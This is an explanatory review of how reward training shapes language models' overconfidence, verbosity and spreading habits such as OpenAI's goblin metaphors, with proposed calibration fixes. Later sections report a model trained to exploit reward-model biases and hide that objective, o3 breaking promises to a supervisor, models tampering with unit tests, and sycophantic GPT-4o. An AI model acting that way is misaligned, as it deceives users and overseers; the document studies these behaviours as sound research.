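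During the first 20 questions, participants relied on 81% of the emphatic answers, of which only 66% were right. This was reasonable, because with a point at stake either way, relying on an answer raised their expected score whenever it was more likely right than wrong, and they couldn't tell from the wording which ones were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference in recovery.

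### Identical answers with different confidence numbers

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models also favour high stated confidence. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and appended a random number to each answer. There were four test conditions:

| Condition | First answer | Second answer |
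|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen, no number | Rejected, no number |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, confidence 0–3 | Rejected, confidence 7–10 |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, confidence 7–10 | The same answer, confidence 0–3 |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, confidence 7–10 | The same answer, confidence 0–3 |

The first condition checks that the reward model can tell better answers from worse ones. The second puts the number in conflict with answer quality. In the last two, the answers differ only in the number.

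The team tested ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained with DPO whose implicit reward can also score answers. Both usually preferred the chosen answer when there were no numbers. When the two answers were identical, both consistently preferred the one with the higher number, even if the answer was a rejected one. In the reversed condition, they picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without numbers.

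None of the conditions compares a high confidence rating with no rating, so the results could reflect a reward for certainty, a penalty on doubt, or both. The penalty is the more likely explanation because emphatic openings scored low in Zhou and colleagues' test, and "Confidence: 2" is itself a strong hedge.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues tested whether this preference affects the policy by comparing two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models' stated confidence varied widely before this training but was mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

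The researchers conclude that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their more detailed results on six datasets, ECE for their Llama3-8B model fell in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompting method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 when the model reasoned step by step. This happened because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, closer to the model's confidence, which was already near 100%.

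The table roughly estimates Llama3-8B's average stated confidence by adding its published ECE and accuracy. This works if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, because ECE then equals average confidence minus accuracy. All the figures are for direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning. In the last column, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the reward model was the usual, uncorrected one.

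| Dataset | Accuracy after ordinary PPO | Stated confidence before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 91% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Object counting | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional knowledge | 50% | 91% | 91% | 100% |

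Ordinary PPO raised stated confidence by only a point or two. When the training answers included confidence scores for the reward model to judge, the policy learned to claim near-total certainty almost every time. Its average AUROC fell to 0.51, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The same change had a similar but smaller effect on the team's Mistral-7B model.

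This is the strongest evidence that a reward model's preference for high confidence scores changes the policy. It also shows that the preference has little effect on the scores the policy states if it is never prompted for them during training.

### A run that left stated confidence unchanged

Lamparth and colleagues found no increase in overconfidence in a 2026 experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and repeated the run with four random seeds. They asked the model for the probability that each of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions was right.

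| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Stated confidence rose only in separate runs that also penalised length. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that RLHF on its own did not damage calibration in this set-up. This counts against the claim that optimising any modern reward model makes a policy state higher confidence.

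However, this result does not contradict Leng and colleagues' mechanism. The training prompts were ordinary instructions from a public dataset, not requests for a confidence score, so the closest comparison is with ordinary PPO, where stated confidence rose by about a point. The 95% confidence interval in the new experiment is 0.78 to 0.82, which does not exclude a rise of that size.

The starting model was already overconfident by 25 percentage points. Meta had instruction-tuned it before the experiment, so the baseline would include any harm to calibration from that stage. The experiment's own training lasted just 600 steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

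The harm to calibration may also depend on the reward model. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to right answers, and checked whether five reward models favoured higher labels on questions where they ranked the right answer first. The correlation was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, and was 0.00 for the DeBERTa model. A reward model whose preference for high confidence correlates with correctness, even weakly, should do less harm to calibration.

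The same reward model heavily penalised verbal hedges, but the GRPO experiment did not count them, so the policy could have stopped writing "I think" in ordinary answers while still giving the same numerical confidence when asked. Tone is separate from both hedging and numerical confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained with RLHF sound more assertive, but the models compared also differed in their base models and training data.

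Reinforcement learning can also fail to change a model's stated confidence because the model rarely samples other values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when a model's stated confidence clusters around a few values before reinforcement learning, it stays clustered even under a reward that penalises miscalibration.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced stated overconfidence in instruction-tuned models to a small group of network components. As a next step, it proposes comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF-trained versions of the models. This comparison would show which training stage is responsible for the overconfidence.

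### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. Neither requires a person to check whether answers are right.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. For each preference pair, the team makes four versions: the chosen answer c and the rejected answer d, each with a high confidence score h and a low one l. The reward model then trains on the loss

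L = −log σ(R(c, h) − R(c, l)) − log σ(R(d, l) − R(d, h)), averaged over all pairs.

The first term is small if high confidence raises the score of the chosen answer, and the second is small if high confidence lowers the score of the rejected one.

| What a high confidence score does to the reward | Loss |
|---|---|
| Adds one point to every answer | 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63 |
| Changes nothing | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
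| Adds a point to chosen answers, subtracts one from rejected answers | 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.63 |

After this training, the reward model gave rejected answers a higher reward when they had low confidence scores than when they had high ones. It ranked answers that had no confidence scores about as well as before.

PPO-M treats the chosen answer as the correct one. If annotators chose a wrong answer because its prose hid the mistake, PPO-M teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer. A chosen answer may also be only the better of two bad ones. The team reduced this problem by keeping only pairs whose answers had clearly different quality scores, but those scores can contain the same errors as the annotators' choices.

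### Adjusting the reward during PPO

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, lets the reward model score what remains, and then uses the confidence score to adjust the result:

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − m) · (s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. After each batch, the running average reward m becomes 0.1 times the batch's mean reward plus 0.9 times the old average.

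Suppose the running average is 1.0 and the new batch has a mean reward of 2.0. The average becomes 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1. An answer that scores 2.1 and states a confidence of 9 out of 10 then earns

2.1 + 2 × (2.1 − 1.1) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.9.

| Reward for the answer alone | Final reward if it states 9 out of 10 | Final reward if it states 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (above average) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
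| 0.1 (below average) | −0.7 | 0.5 |

Stated confidence scales how far an answer's reward is from the running average. At 10 out of 10, that distance doubles, whether the reward is above or below the average. At 0 out of 10, the answer receives exactly the running average, however good or bad it is.

Because this bet's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, the best choice is always one end of the scale rather than an honest probability. Suppose a policy's answers to some kind of question score 2.1 in 60% of cases and 0.1 in the other 40%, and the policy cannot tell them apart. The expected score is 1.3, which is above the running average. Stating a confidence of 6 out of 10 then earns 1.34 on average, and stating 10 out of 10 earns 1.50.

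The running average also combines scores from different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not make those scores comparable. If an easy prompt tends to get high scores, even a poor answer to it could be rewarded for high confidence.

### What the corrections achieved

These are averages over the six datasets for Llama3-8B, again with direct answers:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
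| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% |

Both methods lowered ECE with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement was largest on CommonsenseQA, where ECE fell from 0.17 with ordinary PPO to 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO using the same prompts and an uncorrected reward model. Scores on two tests of general chat ability, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

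AUROC, however, hardly changed and stayed close to chance. ECE improved mostly because the models stated lower confidence overall. On CommonsenseQA, average stated confidence fell from about 94% to 89% with PPO-M and to about 82% with PPO-C, closer to the accuracy of 77%. Users of the corrected models would have a better idea of how often the models are wrong, but would still not know much about which answers to check.

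## How a rewarded habit spreads to other prompts

A habit that earns reward on some prompts can appear on others, as near-total certainty did in Leng and colleagues' experiment. It can spread within a model because every prompt runs through the same parameters, and from one model to the next because developers reuse model outputs as training data.

### One update, many prompts

At each step, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ. A final matrix turns this vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Suppose the policy writes token y in context a, and the answer earns a reward of r. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, works out how this changes the model's output in other contexts. The part of the update that alters the final matrix moves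 the logit of any token v in another context b by

η · r · (φ_a · φ_b) · (1[v = y] − π(v|a)).

Here η is the learning rate, φ_a · φ_b is the dot product of the two feature vectors, and π(v|a) is the probability of v in context a. The last bracket is positive for y and negative for every other token. If the reward and the dot product are both positive, the update makes y more likely relative to every other token in context b, whatever b is about.

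Tomihari found that feature vectors from different samples tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Suppose the feature vectors for two contexts, a and b, have equal length and a similarity of 0.6. An update that raises "goblin" by one logit relative to another word in context a then raises it by 0.6 logits in context b. The odds of "goblin" against that word grow 2.7-fold in a and 1.8-fold in b.

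Changes to the earlier layers can depend on the context, so a model can learn to be playful with one user and formal with another. But training encourages this distinction only if playfulness lowers the reward on some prompts. If a habit doesn't affect the reward on formal prompts, training doesn't discourage it there.

### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

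The earlier increase did not seem alarming, but after GPT-5.4 brought a larger one, OpenAI looked at where the creatures were mentioned. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses did.

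To find the reward responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That percentage gives the direction of the preference but not its size. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the creatures. The covariance formula implies that training makes the word "goblin" more common in either case.

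The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without that prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. The logit formula predicts this if the two contexts have similar feature vectors, because adding to a word's logit multiplies its odds. Suppose goblins initially appear in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 7,800 others. If both rates double, goblins are still 78 times as common in Nerdy answers, so the habit can look confined to one personality even though it is also growing in other answers.

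OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have been the most direct test, but the company does not report one.

### Why the next model still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

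OpenAI attributes this spread partly to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so creatures become more common in the model's outputs. Developers then use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

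Suppose a word appears in 1 in 10,000 answers, and reinforcement learning doubles its rate in each generation of models. The rate reaches 2 in 10,000 every time if each generation is first fine-tuned on fresh human writing, but it grows to 2, then 4, then 8 if each is fine-tuned on the previous model's outputs. Removing the reward at that point stops the growth but leaves the rate at 8 in 10,000, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data.

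OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex. The instruction was never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI does not estimate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs and how much from rewards in its own training.

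### How far a habit travels

The goblins inspired a controlled experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned each model with a single system prompt on answers that always contained the word "goblin", then counted goblins in its answers under other system prompts. They tested three other habits in the same way: flattering the user, reasoning briefly and cheating on coding tests. With four habits, 15 training prompts and two base models, they fine-tuned 120 models.

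They define the narrowness of a habit as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. To predict narrowness, they ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each system prompt, averaged the internal activations, and measured how far each average lay from the average for the model's default prompt. The further away a training prompt was, the narrower the habit tended to be. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, though it was stronger for some habits than for others.

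When a model learned the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default prompt, the habit spread widely to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues largely prevented this with an extra KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers under the default prompt close to what they were before training.

| Model | Penalty | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
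|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Flattery learned under other prompts had a narrowness of 20.7 points in fresh models, but 7.4 points in models that had first learned to write about goblins under the default prompt. New habits may therefore spread more easily in a model that has been through many rounds of training.

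When a model learned to mention goblins under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's account, because narrowness is a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI measured relative growth. If a habit rises from 1% to 60% under a playful prompt and from 0.01% to 0.6% elsewhere, it is narrow by the first measure but has spread fully by the second, since both rates grew sixtyfold. The training also differed. The goblin experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's models picked up the habit from a reward.

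### The flattery update of 2025

A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

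Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward is one point lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, and the thumbs reward is two points higher.

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Net advantage of flattery |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2 |

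If the weight starts at 20% and two changes would each add ten points, either change alone leaves flattery at a disadvantage. Both together give it an advantage, and training begins to make it more common.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they were unlikely to reveal a bias in the thumbs ratings used for training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

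The evidence about what caused the flattery is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it published no comparison of reward scores for flattering and frank answers. A flattering tone is also harder to search for than mentions of goblins. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says that behaviour problems can now block a model's release.

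### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Goblin metaphors look like a habit the model absorbed because training made certain words more likely. A model could also represent its grader, which can be a reward model, a test or a monitor, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model does this.

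If a model learns that graders now dislike creature metaphors, it will keep using them if they are just a habit, but stop if it is seeking reward. A reward-seeking model could also adopt a bias it was never rewarded for. For example, it might write longer answers only because its training data describe reward models that favour length.

Anthropic researchers deliberately built a model of this kind in 2025, and four teams of people then investigated its hidden objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

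1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, however inappropriate.
2. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. The reward for each answer was the number of the described biases that it exploited. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The researchers kept five biases out of this stage as a test.
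3. They trained the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

The second stage made the model exploit the biases more often, including the five it had only read about. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers made it exploit the biases in the training data more often but the other five less often. After the third stage, the model almost never mentioned the biases under automated questioning.

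Training had not rewarded the five held-out biases, so the model was not just repeating rewarded habits. But it may have learned to do whatever the documents described, rather than what reward models prefer. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model news articles, one of which attributed a new preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Llama model followed reward models' preferences only slightly more than other preferences, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In a version built on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The experiment shows that developers can instil the objective of following reward models' preferences, but not that ordinary RLHF produces it.

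### Does reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking that nobody had deliberately introduced. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The method changes the model's beliefs about what graders reward and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and papers that treat the grader's preference as a fact. These documents never show an AI model acting on the preference, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

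A model that reads that graders like some coding style may also infer that users like it. Every set of documents therefore gives the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy reads the reverse. Then

grader gap = (share of answers with f in the first copy) − (share with f in the second).

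A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team first tried the method on three models it had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, it wrongly showed a slight lean toward the grader in the model trained to please users.

The researchers tested o3 on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning relative to that of each alternative: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

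They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
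| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents. The large gap therefore comes mainly from the second copy, which kept its promises after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on tasks where they could earn rewards by tampering with unit tests. On one coding-style choice, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

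The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting, so a model that attends to its grader in coding may not do so in conversation. They did not test answer length or expressions of certainty.

### Tracing length and confidence

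No developer seems to have traced padding or overconfidence from a reward to a released model in as much public detail as OpenAI traced the goblins. The goblin case makes it plausible that rewarding length or certainty on some prompts also affects answers to other prompts, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Developers could audit for hedges in the same way, by comparing the rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without "I think". An audit for length would be harder because length is difficult to separate from content.

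The available evidence covers only parts of this process. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use much more often than models without it, and found that human evaluators prefer texts containing many of these words. This links human preference to word overuse, but does not show that the habit spreads across prompts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model trained on its own answers after a language model had judged them, and its answers grew longer. The paper notes that judged quality is known to correlate with length, but does not establish that this caused the growth.

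*Ring-Zero* (2026) traces growing answer length to the loss function rather than to a biased reward model. The paper describes a trillion-parameter model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without human-annotated data. The model's answers kept getting longer, even on easy questions that it already solved at the first attempt. The loss function gave every token equal weight, so long answers had more influence on each update. In a comparison on a smaller model, length stayed flat when the loss adjusted for the length of each answer.

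## Rewards that only check correctness

Developers train reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards, which are typically 1 if a program verifies that the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Padding and overconfidence can still grow during this training, though the evidence is more consistent for overconfidence. A biased reward model cannot be the cause, because the program has no learned preference for length or tone.

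### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 30% chance of being right. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses earns 30 points on average and gives 70 wrong answers, while a model that always says "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

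The reward also doesn't depend on wording. "It was 4 March" and "I'm not sure, but perhaps 4 March" both score 1 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learned reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalised hedges, but a correctness check penalises uncertainty only when the model refuses to answer. It also gives the model no reason to keep a hedge.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident falsehoods start in pretraining and survive because of incentives like these. They prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements from a set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot classify the ones it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once,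 the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, while one gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the scores that developers use to choose between models, but a training reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else also favors guessing over abstaining.

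### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The model should answer if its confidence is above the threshold and abstain if it is below.

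| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 |

The right threshold depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question. They tested this on four models from 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model either answered normally or used a check in which it generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed.

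| Model | Accuracy with no stated penalty: normal, with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1: normal, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included the penalty, so whether it looks worth adopting depends on which score is used. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were overconfident even when they were told the penalty for an error. The experiment tested this only as a way of grading models and did not train them with it.

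### Overconfidence without a reward model

Like preference training, a correctness reward makes a model's token probabilities more extreme. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit appendicitis with a probability of 60% and a kidney stone with a probability of 40%. A policy that gives each diagnosis in proportion to its probability is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always answers appendicitis is right 60% of the time. Training therefore favours the second policy, whose token probabilities suggest certainty. A KL penalty would limit this shift, but developers of reasoning models often leave it out because a rule-based check stays accurate however far the policy moves, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

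Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, measured the loss of alternative answers on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. Only 62% of the diagnoses were distinct when they drew three separate answers from a model trained on correctness alone. They then trained a model to list three different diagnoses in one response and rewarded each correct one. This model covered more of the correct diagnoses and used 677 tokens instead of 1,191, but its first diagnosis was right less often (42% against 50%).

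Stated confidence rises too, even if the model never states it during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward that checked only the answer. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%.

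That increase is larger than the one or two points that Leng and colleagues found after ordinary PPO with a learned reward model, although the models and tasks differ. Their runs with confidence prompts showed that a reward model that favours certainty is enough to raise stated confidence, but stated confidence can also rise without one.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and to subtract the squared gap between q and the outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

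reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The squared gap is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to grade forecasts since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.20. The squared gap makes the true probability the best confidence to state, whereas the linear adjustment in PPO-C favours the ends of the scale. A model that states the true probability p earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

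The correctness term is essential because if the reward were only the negative squared gap, a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct would average −0.24.

Damani and colleagues removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each HotpotQA question, so that some questions were much harder to answer than others. These are the results for the base model and for two versions trained with GRPO:

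| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. AUROC also rose, so the stated confidence became useful for deciding which answers to check. On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of the correctness-only model. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, at almost the same accuracy.

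Other work suggests the gain depends on the starting model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that RLCR lowered ECE on Qwen3-8B but did not raise AUROC. Before training, this model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of answers, so there were few low values to reinforce. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Fine-tuning the model first on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level improved both ECE and AUROC for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

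### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to be accurate conflicts with training it to state confidence that matches its accuracy. Suppose an overconfident model is right half the time, and states 90% confidence when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 80%, but its accuracy is 50%. Training can lower the average confidence by making the 90% answers rarer, but this also lowers accuracy because those answers are correct.

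Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the gradient that reduces calibration error points partly against the gradient that raises accuracy. (A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters improves an objective fastest.)

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the tokens of the reasoning and the answer only for correctness. It rewards the tokens of the confidence number only for how close that number is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If two of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones.

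The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, correctness only, with confidence taken from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

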